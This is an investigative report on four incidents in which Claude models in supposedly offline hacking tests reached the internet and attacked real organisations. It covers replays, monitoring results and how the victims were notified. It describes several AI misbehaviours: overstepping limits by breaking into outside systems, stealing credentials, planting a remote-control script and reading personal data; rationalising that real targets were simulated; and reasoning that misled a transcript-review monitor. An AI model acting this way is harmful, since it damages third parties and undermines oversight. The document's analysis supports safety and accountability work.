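Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation suggested that the environment was real. When the model reached the Stripe page, for example, it called the checkout simulated in its reasoning, but the translation described a real checkout having loaded.

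A second tool showed that words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", were active inside the model at 11.6% of positions in the text where it called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable passages. Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and when it describes the page as real, that might reflect the page's appearance more than the model's beliefs about it.

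The tool also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, but did so consistently for only 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%). The model was openly arguing that it could continue, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the answer. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Replays with other models and monitors

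Other Claude models were much less willing to carry out the plan. Anthropic repeated its nine-model comparison, starting from action 67 of this transcript. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of the re-runs, the lowest rate of the nine. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did so every time. The limits of one-turn replays apply here too, but the figures do show that the plan was not the obvious next step for every model in that position. Anthropic found a similar gap in simulations of the incident.

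Mythos 5's reasoning also caused errors in Anthropic's transcript-review tool, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor identify its intentions, but here the reasoning repeatedly and wrongly stated that everything was simulated, which led the tool to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the tool flagged about 50%.

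Claude Code's auto-mode classifier did better and would have blocked 66% of the model's actions. In a limited number of re-runs, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, whereas Opus 4.7 had generally given up its attack. Mythos 5's workarounds were simple, and the classifier often blocked those too. Anthropic therefore expects that auto mode would largely have stopped the attack, although it did not test how often the model would eventually get past the classifier.

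## An unreleased research model and the company on a neighbouring network address

An unreleased research model lost its assigned target partway through an exercise, broke into an unrelated company's web application while looking for a replacement, and stopped once it recognised the company as real. In July, Anthropic treated this as good news because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had both carried on until something else ended their attacks. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the research model would usually have carried on too.

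The model is an internal prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release. It is probably about as capable as Mythos 5. The run seems to date from June 2026, because the model's reasoning at one point mentions that date on the systems and raises the possibility that it was false.

### From the lost target to its neighbours

For its first 471 actions, the model attacked its target through a gateway, as intended. The test environment automatically shut the target machine down after its 24-hour limit, and the model found it offline at action 486. An early version of Opus 4.6 had also lost its target in January, for a different reason.

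While searching for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and a series of tests to work out whether this internet was real, and by action 628 it had decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned the network addresses around its old target, in case one of them held the flag. Anthropic estimated that the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

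Cloud companies rent addresses to many customers, so neighbouring addresses often belong to strangers. The model briefly considered that it might be looking at the public internet, but decided that the live machines it had found were targets for other contestants and that it was therefore allowed to attack them.

That conclusion was weak even on the model's own assumptions, because another contestant's target is not open for everyone else to attack. When Anthropic later questioned it, the model said in one answer that it would not attack other participants' infrastructure whatever its goal, although by its own account it had been doing so.

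When Anthropic replayed the transcript from action 764, just before the model began attacking neighbouring network addresses, the model attacked them again in almost every replay.

### A long test with the wrong answer

Unlike Mythos 5, the research model systematically tested whether the internet was real, and some of its evidence was ambiguous. A security certificate exactly matched the publicly known fingerprint of a genuine issuer, which pointed to the real internet. But a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection through its route.

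Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to a separate copy of the model, which classified 66% of them as signs of the real internet. During the run, the model had classified only 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and it had not classified the rest. In replays of this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The gap suggests that the model favoured the answer that let it continue, though the prompt's false statement about internet access may have contributed. The model still inquired more honestly than Mythos 5, which clearly labelled about 1% of the evidence as real. Part of that difference arises because the research model's figure covers only the stage when it was actively debating the question.

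The model also admitted its bias more readily. When Anthropic suggested that it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, the model agreed at least partly every time and fully in 60% of answers. In 28% of answers, it also changed its conclusion about whether it was on the real internet. Because the question was leading, the 28% figure is the most informative.

The model did not always give up after changing its mind. In another set of replays, Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. The model never tried to attack the targets in front of it, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. On a network full of real machines, that search could easily have led to another mistake.

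The model's stated principles were also a poor guide to what it would do. When asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

### What the model did to the company

Between actions 772 and 1028, the model used common techniques to break into one company's internet-facing application. In July Anthropic mentioned credentials on an exposed debug page (a page that shows developers an application's inner workings) and SQL injection, which means slipping database commands into an application's input. In September Anthropic described the model using access tokens and passwords.

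The September report described two kinds of damage that had not appeared in July. The model downloaded files from the company's system and inserted a remote-control script. Such a script generally lets an intruder run commands on a machine from elsewhere, so it can stay dangerous after the intruder leaves, especially if someone else finds it.

In a correction on 10 September, Anthropic said the model tried to get into several neighbouring systems but gained access to only one. This makes the known damage considerably smaller, but a timeline in the September report still describes the model breaking into neighbouring "hosts" and "their cloud accounts", in the plural. Access to a company's cloud account can be more serious than access to one application, because the account may control other machines and stored data. Anthropic has not explained how far the model got into any such account.

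One excerpt from the model's reasoning included the argument that taking over some exposed cloud infrastructure was a legitimate part of the challenge, that doing so was harmless and reversible, and that careful use was defensible because the alternative was getting no flag. Anthropic does not say whose infrastructure this was or whether the model took it over.

Several other basic facts are missing:

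- what the downloaded files contained, and whether they included anyone's personal information
- whether the model ever used the remote-control script
- whether the model, the company or anyone else removed the script
- whether the failed attempts disrupted any of the other systems

Irregular's public statement does not supply these missing details. The damage could therefore range from a few harmless files and an inactive script to a serious data breach with a working back door.

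### How the attack ended

According to Anthropic, the model worked through neighbouring applications from action 1100 and came across a real company's name. At action 1238 it recognised the company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July Anthropic had said instead that the model stopped because it realised the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. Both clues could have contributed.

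By then the model had taken more than 200 actions since the break-in stage ended. Stopping could prevent further harm to the company, but the model had probably already taken the files and planted the script.

After the stop, the model left this company alone but did not give up the exercise. The run continued to action 1329, and Anthropic does not describe what the model did in those last 90 or so actions. When Anthropic questioned the model just after the stop, every answer identified its targets as real third-party systems, but at a few later points only about 10% to 30% of answers did. The model may have moved on to something it thought was simulated, or it may have started to lose its recognition that the targets were real.

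In July, Anthropic cited the fact that the model had stopped as one reason for "cautious optimism" about preventing this type of incident. But it added that the model had gone further than Anthropic would want, and that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic had not yet tested whether the model would do the same thing again.

### How often the model would have stopped

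For the September report, Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had originally stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. Anthropic then varied what the model saw, or wrote the first sentence of its reasoning and let it continue.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
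| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name or other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence that chance played a large part. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model with the same history can act differently each time. The usual worry about replays is that a long record of hacking pushes the model towards more hacking. That matters less here because the model had the same record in the original run.

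Although the figure is low, the signs of a real company probably mattered, because the model never backed off when the company looked fictitious. Still, a drop from 5.5% to zero is small. The model always backed off when its own reasoning already stated that the situation was real, so the difficulty was in getting it to reach that conclusion. A sentence planted in a model's reasoning also influences it much more than a clue on a web page does, as the rise to 14% with a neutral sentence suggests.

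Ten actions is also a short window, and a model that missed the company's name at first might have noticed it later. Anthropic points out that even a small chance of stopping adds up if the model decides afresh each time. If the chance were 5.5% in every ten actions, independently, the model would have had about a 40% chance of stopping in the remaining 90 actions, and would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance. If the decisions were closely linked, so that a model that explained away the name once would keep doing so, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but the model's habit of fitting new evidence into the replica theory makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

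The exact figure of 5.5% is uncertain because another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' replies after the first step of each replay. If those replies contained fewer signs of a real company than the real systems would have shown, the figure is too low. But the true rate would have to be much higher before anyone could call the stop dependable.

The research model also looks better than most other Claude models in the same test. Starting from the same point, Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other six models in none. One of those six was Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, so the result weakens the July suggestion that more advanced models respond better. The comparison is limited, though, because the other models were again continuing an attack they had not started.

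### A way to give up

Anthropic also ran replays in which the instructions told the model it could end the exercise with a command, without penalty, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model quit in every one of these replays within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

This is strong evidence that the harm was avoidable. At that point the model had not scanned neighbouring addresses or entered anyone's system, so a working way to quit would very probably have prevented the incident. The evidence also suggests that the model was not trying to attack whatever it could find. It kept going at least partly because the exercise gave it a goal it could no longer reach and no accepted way to give up.

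The result is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders. Anthropic reads it as a sign that the model was somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real, but a model whose target has just stopped working has a good reason to quit even if it has no concern for outsiders. The new instructions also described the model's situation almost exactly.

A second version of the test is more relevant to that question. It started at the stage when the model was debating whether the internet was real, and the model quit in only 40% of replays, even with ten turns to do so. That figure suggests some hesitation but also a growing commitment to the task. Anthropic reports no version that offered the exit after the break-in had begun, so the perfect result at the start does not show that the model would have abandoned an attack already under way.

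### What else might have ended the attack

If the model had not stopped itself, little else could have stopped it, because the test had no live monitor to cut off a model that reached the internet. Anthropic built one while its evaluations were paused in the summer. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Anthropic's misuse filters would have ended this run too, but its hacking tests run without them. The filters flagged more than 40% of the model's turns even when they judged only its actions, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, a far smaller share than for Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects this is because the attack looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier is told to allow. The few blocks might still have helped,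 because in replays the model rarely tried to continue the attack after one.

The tool that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged the run, but mainly because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the commands and results, the tool flagged nothing. If the model had not noticed the harm, which it was unlikely to do, the attack might have gone on for longer, and this tool would probably have missed it too.

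## An early Claude Opus 4.6 and the incident found months later

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise before it broke into an outside party's machine, but the quit command did not work. In Anthropic's replays, the research model always gave up when its target disappeared if it had a working way to quit.

The run took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The model was a checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a copy saved partway through training, rather than the released version.

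### A broken target and a broken exit

The model caused the first problem when it apparently gave its target machine, by accident, a network address that another machine was already using. Two machines cannot reliably share an address, so the target became unreachable and the exercise became impossible.

The model recognised this and entered a command to end the task. According to Anthropic, the command failed because of a misconfiguration in its evaluation harness, the software that runs a model through a test. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, for a total of eight attempts, not the seven that The Register counted in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026).

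Irregular built the environment with the open connection, but the harness was Anthropic's. Anthropic has not explained what was wrong with the command, whether its other tests used the same one, or what would have happened if the model had stopped issuing commands.

On 31 August Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they run it, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. That check would not have helped here, since the target worked until the model broke it, but a working way for the model to exit the test probably would have.

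### What the model did to the outside party

The model first tried other permitted ways of reaching its target. When those failed, it explored its surroundings and found the same route to the internet that the research model later used. It came across an outside party's machine that it could enter. A file on that machine listed a password, which gave the model administrator access.

With that access, the model collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read the personal information of one person associated with the outside party. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

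The changed settings may have done the most lasting harm. Anthropic has not said what they were or whether anyone has changed them back. Settings that made the system easier for one intruder to enter may also have made it easier for others. Anthropic did not know about the change until August, so unless the outside party fixed the settings and replaced its credentials for some other reason, both could have stayed open to misuse for about seven months.

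The privacy harm is hard to judge because Anthropic has not said what the information was. It concerned one person, compared with 433 users in the Opus 4.7 incident. Anthropic says the person was associated with the party whose machine the model entered, whereas The Register's article links them to the organisation that built the test.

Anthropic's report is also slightly unclear about how many parties the model attacked. The main text describes one machine and one affected party, but a summary graphic refers to "third parties". At one point the model noted when all the machines in a private cloud network had started, so it could evidently see information about several, though this does not show that it entered them.

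### A doubt that changed nothing

The model briefly considered that it might be attacking strangers. At action 904 it reasoned that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud machines. At action 911 it considered both whether one address belonged to an unrelated Windows server and whether it could connect to that server with a password hash it had captured. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, which some Windows services accept in place of the password.

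By action 1271 the model was treating the fact that the machines had all started at the same time as a sign that someone had set them up for the exercise after all. This was weak evidence, because a company that starts its servers automatically would produce the same pattern. At action 1576 the model was considering whether one of the machines held the flag.

Anthropic found that 87% of the model's reasoning passages treated its targets as part of the exercise. About 1% raised the possibility of an unrelated party, and none questioned whether the attack was authorised. Unlike Mythos 5 and the research model, this model never described the environment as simulated in these passages. Its mistake was closer to that of Opus 4.7, which also assumed it was allowed to attack anything it could reach. But Opus 4.7 had a matching company name as some basis for its assumption, and Anthropic mentions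 no such link here.

These percentages may not cover the whole run. Anthropic counted three passages that raised the doubt. If those were about 1% of the passages it analysed, it analysed roughly 300, but the run lasted at least 1,576 actions. The model may often have acted without writing down its reasoning, or Anthropic may have analysed only part of the run.

Anthropic also paused the transcript and questioned the model. In 79% of its answers, the model said the machines had been built for the exercise, and in 21% it said they belonged to a real third party that had agreed to take part. It never gave an unrelated third party as the most likely explanation, and it always said it was authorised. Opus 4.7 had withdrawn the same claim when asked more specific questions. Anthropic does not report asking Opus 4.6 anything as specific, so its answers may show only that it had never thought about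 the matter.

### Why Anthropic is less concerned

Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort when it lost its target and kept trying to abort later. This is a good reason to doubt that the model was determined to finish the task whatever the consequences, but being unable to abort did not force it to collect more credentials or read someone's personal information. Anthropic has not published when the later attempts came, so it is unclear whether the model tried to abort once it was inside the machine.

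Anthropic's other reason is that its training has changed many of these behaviours considerably since this model. Its own tests give mixed support for that claim. The tests used the standard Opus 4.6, not the January checkpoint. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | 21% | 31% | 33% |
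| Tried to get out of a simulated closed environment | 56% | 15% | 0% |
| Went ahead when replaying the research model's run from just before it attacked its neighbours | About 15% | Nearly always | About 25% |

The newer models did much better only at staying inside a closed environment. The last test most resembles the January incident because it involves a lost target and strangers' machines within reach. In that test, the standard Opus 4.6 was more careful than either newer model. Later training may have corrected the fault in the checkpoint, or the one-turn replay may be a poor guide. Anthropic is wary of ranking its models closely on the simulated tests.

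Anthropic studied this incident in less depth than the others because it found the run late and the model was old and trained differently. It did not re-run the model with edited evidence or report what its monitoring tools would have caught. Anthropic's lower concern therefore depends mainly on the model's recorded actions, written reasoning and answers to questions.

METR, which is to investigate all four incidents, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but had the impression that there might be more troubling behaviours "that have not yet been detected". It was not referring to the January run, which was still unread in Anthropic's records.

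### Why nobody found the run until August

Anthropic had no routine check that was sure to catch the January run. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but it explained on 31 August that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If someone had read the January transcript promptly, Anthropic might well have closed the connection before the other incidents happened.

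The July search also missed a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic had looked for break-ins among 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day. It used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic noticed the missed batch and found the Opus 4.6 run in it.

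SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes this as a separate batch, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's account. If so, the mistake happened in working out which tests had been online, not in the agents' review of the January transcript. The mistake made Anthropic's July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April wrong by about three months.

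After finding the run, Anthropic searched far more widely.

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Agentic search | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model |
| August, missed batch | Not published | Scan, not described further | Opus 4.6 |
| Wider search, reported on 9 September | About 481 million | Filter for signs of internet access, then review by Claude | The same four |

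The wider search covered all the transcripts of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training tasks, many tests unrelated to hacking, and other logs. A first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. Anthropic says the search found no other case of "similar or worse severity".

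### How far the searches support a count of four

The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many serious break-ins in its own tests. It found all four known incidents again, and it avoided the apparent weakness of the July search, which depended on knowing in advance which tests were online.

Finding those incidents again is a limited check, though, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. It has not published an error rate for either stage or said how many transcripts a person read. Using Claude as the reviewer is also risky because Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's other review tools. The wider search did catch that run, but a break-in in which the model never mentioned a real company would be harder to spot.

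The number also depends on what counts as severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes more unwanted actions, some of them on US government websites. In one category, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic rates all these cases as much less severe and says they had minimal impact, though running commands on a server this way also sounds like a break-in. It gives few details, partly at the request of the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot check how it separated severe cases from the rest.

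At least one of the lesser cases was found after the September report. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The wider search may not have covered that test, or may have passed over the tip because it was not a break-in. Either way, the search did not find all the harm Claude did to outsiders.

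The count also leaves out tests that deliberately allowed internet access. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

There were therefore at least four serious break-ins in Anthropic's tests that were meant to be offline, and probably not many more. Claude affected outsiders more than four times during testing overall.

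### How the press received the disclosure

Much of the coverage focused on the delay. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story published by KSL, presented the incident as a sign that developers struggle to detect and contain unexpected behaviour. Reuters called the July search "company-wide", but it covered only hacking tests.

Anthropic found the January run while gathering records for an outside investigator, before the wider search began. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly argued that if finding a January incident takes a search on that scale, rules that require companies to report incidents they know about will miss a lot. That argument wrongly assumes that the wider search found the run. SecurityWeek's headline gives the same impression, although its article has the order right. The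 episode is better evidence for keeping complete records of which tests are online than for scanning hundreds of millions of transcripts.

The outlets also disagreed about what kind of failure this was. The Next Web saw a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", because one partner had built all four environments. That fits the open connection but leaves out the broken exit, which was Anthropic's fault. The Register focused on the model's conduct, writing that the incident would be a crime if a person had done it. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* called it the fourth time that Anthropic's models had mistakenly gained internet access. That is an undercount, since the four incidents alone involved seven runs, and it makes the harm sound milder than a break-in.

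The Next Web praised the September report as "unusually specific for a corporate disclosure". Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, wrote that the wider search had found no cases beyond the four, but left out Anthropic's qualification about severity. Muncaster also noted that news of METR's investigation came a day after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute. The British MP Liam Byrne said the Financial Times report raised serious questions about the institute's access to new models.

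## How the affected organisations were told and how they responded

Anthropic told the affected organisations about the break-ins privately, and none of them appears to have commented publicly since. On 22 November, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Mythos 5 malware, *Incident 1628* (2026), still listed the victims as "Unidentified companies", and the only responses attached to it came from Anthropic.

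### From discovery to notice

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and identified three incidents on 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its report on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organisations. On 9 September, after finding the Opus 4.6 run, Anthropic wrote that it had "notified all affected parties".

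| Model | Break-in | Discovery | Notice | Time from break-in to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later, probably April | 24 July | 27 July | Three to four months, if in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not published; 18 July if mlflow-ui was the package | 24 July | 27 July | Nine days, if so |
| Unreleased research model | June | 24 July | 27 July | Four to eight weeks |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | August or early September | Six to eight months |

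One of the first three organisations was told later than the table shows, between 27 July and 9 September, which could add about six weeks to its wait. The June date fits the research model's reasoning and also appears in a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Greg Casar (2026), who was replying to answers the company gave Congress on 24 August.

The three days between discovery and notice included a weekend, and Anthropic presumably needed some of that time to work out whose systems its models had entered. A faster warning would have been better, since stolen credentials keep working until someone changes them. But most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual outgoing traffic before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic had not answered. If someone had seen such traffic, the organisations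 could have been warned much sooner.

Anthropic has not said which of the three organisations it could not reach in July, or why. Security vendors are used to receiving reports about their systems, so it was more likely one of the other two, though this is a guess. If it was the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, which suffered the most serious known damage, that company was the last of the three to find out.

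It is also not quite certain that Anthropic ever reached the third organisation. In July it wrote that it had "notified" all three on the Monday, and in the next sentence said that it had been able to reach two, so it was evidently counting unanswered messages as notification. It used the same verb in September but no longer mentioned trying to reach anyone, which suggests that it had succeeded.

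Anthropic's decision to publish its report before the third organisation knew about the break-in was defensible. The report contained little that would help an attacker find the company, and Anthropic used it to encourage other AI companies to review their own tests. However, the company's staff could have read about the break-in in the news without realising that it had happened at their company.

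The party in the January incident waited longest to be told, and Anthropic has published the least about how it was told, saying only that it gave notice after finding the run. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reported that there were no further details, and The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* noted that Anthropic had not described the systems involved.

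Congress may have had an incomplete account for part of this time. According to Casar, Anthropic's reply of 24 August dated the earliest incident to April and did not fully answer whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found the January run in August, but has not said whether it did so before or after replying.

### What the organisations had noticed

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins, according to Anthropic's post. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), from the Associated Press, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* both repeated this from the post, and neither quoted the organisations.

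Near the end of the same post, Anthropic claimed more broadly that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity". It could not have known this about the third organisation, which it had not reached. It knew only that the organisation had not contacted Anthropic. Anthropic has not said whether the party in the January incident noticed anything.

Even the narrower claim is worrying, because two of the break-ins should have been relatively easy to notice. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked lost a user account, and its backend stopped responding during the attack. The security vendor ran a scanner built to catch malicious packages. Yet at least one of these two organisations must have missed the activity, since two of the three affected organisations did.

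An organisation could miss an intrusion like this for ordinary reasons. Someone who logs in with a stolen password can look much like its owner, and machines on the public internet constantly receive automated probes. An organisation that did notice something would probably have struggled to connect it with Anthropic.

The organisations found out because of an attack on another company, Hugging Face. It detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models, OpenAI disclosed it, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, because Anthropic did review a sample of its transcripts and might eventually have found one. But the January run had gone unread for about six months when the search began, and a company whose passwords have been stolen needs to know sooner than that.

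### Repairing the damage

In July Anthropic said it was working "to remediate" (close the security holes and undo the damage) with the two organisations it had reached. It did not mention this work in September.

Each organisation had different clean-up work to do. The security vendor had to replace the stolen credentials and keep valid keys away from its scanner. The company at the neighbouring network address had to find and remove a remote-control script. The party in the January incident had to reverse changes to its settings. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had the hardest job, because other intruders, possibly other AI models, had also been in its system.

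Anthropic could use its transcripts to give an affected organisation a nearly exact list of what to check, which an investigator would ordinarily have to piece together from whatever logs the organisation had kept. Anthropic has not said whether it shared the relevant parts of the transcripts or paid for any of the work. The transcripts would be little help in working out what the other intruders did.

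The same records create a further privacy problem. They include the replies that the models received, so they probably contain copies of some of the email addresses, chat histories and credentials that the models took. In August, 22 members of Congress asked in a letter what data the models had accessed, retained or exposed (Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic does not say in either of its reports whether it has deleted these copies, or whether it removed personal information before giving METR access to the transcripts.

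### PyPI's part

PyPI's security systems had already removed the malware when Anthropic found the run in July and contacted the PyPI team. Anthropic sent them "the relevant indicators". Indicators are technical traces, such as file contents or network addresses, that help defenders recognise an attack. PyPI could use these to look for related accounts and packages, including any remnants of the second package that the model was preparing when its session ended.

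PyPI does not appear to have published its own account of the incident. It did publish one about a different attack in April 2026, after attackers put malware into two established packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. PyPI named both packages, pointed readers to security advisories and described how its staff had worked with the maintainers to replace access tokens and remove the malicious releases. Staff also recommended Trusted Publishers, a way of publishing packages without a long-lived password, which both projects have since adopted.

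Claude's package needed less publicity because all 15 systems that installed it probably belonged to security vendors, whereas LiteLLM and telnyx had real users who needed to know whether they had installed a bad version. Knowing the package's name would still have helped the vendors, because they could have searched their records for it.

### StepSecurity and the other vendors

Anthropic's description of the security company fitted many businesses, and people began asking StepSecurity, which also scans packages, whether it was the victim. StepSecurity had received no notice from Anthropic, but this was weak evidence that it was unaffected, because Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations.

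StepSecurity asked Anthropic directly whether it was affected. On 31 July, the day after the disclosure, Sharma announced that Anthropic had confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not one of the three affected organisations and had not missed any attempt to contact it. Sharma's article also said that the victims were aware and that repairs were under way, which was premature because the third organisation had not yet been reached.

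Anthropic's silence caused StepSecurity little trouble. The company received some questions from outsiders, sent Anthropic a message and publicly denied being the victim in an article that also advertised its products. Other vendors were in a harder position. Saying nothing could make a vendor look as though it was hiding something, but if it denied being the victim without written confirmation, its customers had only its word.

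Denials like this also make it harder to keep the affected vendor anonymous. If every uninvolved vendor obtained a letter from Anthropic and published it, the affected vendor would be the only one without a letter. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Anthropic could not be sure of keeping that vendor's identity private if it cleared everyone who asked.

The confirmation established only that StepSecurity was not among the three organisations whose systems Claude had broken into. StepSecurity's scanner could still have been one of the 14 other systems that ran the package, because Anthropic did not count the operators of those systems among the three.

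### What Anthropic has not disclosed

In their letter, the 22 members of Congress asked when Anthropic had first contacted the affected companies and what rules it had for reporting such incidents to them. Three weeks later, Casar listed the question about reporting rules among those Anthropic had not fully answered, and set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic published its second report on 9 September. It described the models' behaviour in great detail but covered notification in two short sentences.

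Neither of Anthropic's reports gives any of the following:

- the names of the affected organisations
- what the repairs cost, and who paid
- whether anyone told the users whose data Opus 4.7 read, or the person whose information Opus 4.6 read
- whether the company that Opus 4.7 attacked got its deleted data back
- whether the operators of the other 14 scanners count as "affected parties"

The Record also asked Anthropic and Irregular whether any of the organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch. Neither company responded.

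The most important question is whether the users were told. The 433 people on the model's list may not know that it downloaded their email addresses and went through their chats. Anthropic would normally leave it to the company to tell them, since they are the company's users and have no relationship with Anthropic. But a small company might not tell them, even if the law requires it, and Anthropic could at least say whether it asked the company to do so.

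In its September report, Anthropic refers to all 15 installers, including the 14 scanners, as "third parties", but does not say whether it contacted them all. It may not have been able to, because it may have worked out what kind of system each one was without learning who ran it. It says only that it believes they were security vendors. No leak is known from any of the 14 scanners, but their operators would still have good reason to check, because the vendor that leaked its credentials had probably thought its own scanner was safe.

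### For and against naming the victims

Anthropic says it is holding back most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. This was a strong reason at first, because in July one organisation had not heard about the break-ins and the others had only just learned of them. Publishing their names would have told other attackers where to find weak passwords, and perhaps a working remote-control script. Anthropic also could not have undone the disclosure, and any organisation that wanted to be identified could name itself at any time.

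Publicity could also be unfair to these organisations, which did not agree to take part in a test. It could do some of them more damage than the break-in did, especially the security vendor, which would have to explain to its customers why its malware scanner had exposed its keys.

However, the organisations' anonymity creates problems for other people. The vendor's customers cannot tell whether the database that Mythos 5 entered held any of their data. Users of the application that Opus 4.7 attacked cannot take precautions unless the company has warned them. Journalists cannot ask the organisations whether Anthropic's account of the damage is right. The American radio station WDEZ published a table of the summer's incidents that names Hugging Face and the New York company Modal Labs in OpenAI's case, but none of the organisations in Anthropic's.

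Anthropic also benefits from this secrecy. Nobody outside the company has contradicted its account of what the models did to these organisations, and no angry customer or chief executive has appeared in the coverage. Anthropic did not necessarily choose secrecy for its own sake. The organisations may well have asked for it, but Anthropic has not said whether they did.

The case for withholding the names is still stronger than the case for publishing them, at least for organisations that want to stay anonymous, but it does not justify all of Anthropic's other omissions. Without identifying anyone, Anthropic could publish the date of each break-in, say whether the users have been told and confirm that the deleted account has been restored.

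Whether the package name should have been withheld is harder to judge. A saved copy of the malware might have shown where it sent the stolen credentials, so there was reason to withhold the name until the vendor had changed those credentials. After that, publishing the name would have let other vendors check their scanners, and Corgea (2026) and others would not have had to guess it.

The transcripts are harder to release safely, because small details in them could identify an organisation. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims while it withheld the logs. METR's investigation partly meets that objection. If its agreement with Anthropic allows it to contact the affected organisations, METR could also ask them privately when they heard from Anthropic and whether the damage has been repaired.

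## Similar incidents in which the outside party spoke publicly

None of the organisations in the four Claude incidents has publicly described what happened, but three other incidents in the summer of 2026 show more about how outsiders notice and respond to harm from AI tests. Hugging Face published an account of a break-in by OpenAI's models. The maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted, and the Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic over a false murder tip.

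### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had got into some of its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent had come from one of its own tests. Hugging Face first described the intruder as an "agentic security-research harness" running an unknown model, according to Willison, a software developer who collected the two companies' statements. That description was close to the truth, but Hugging Face had not worked out whose system it was.

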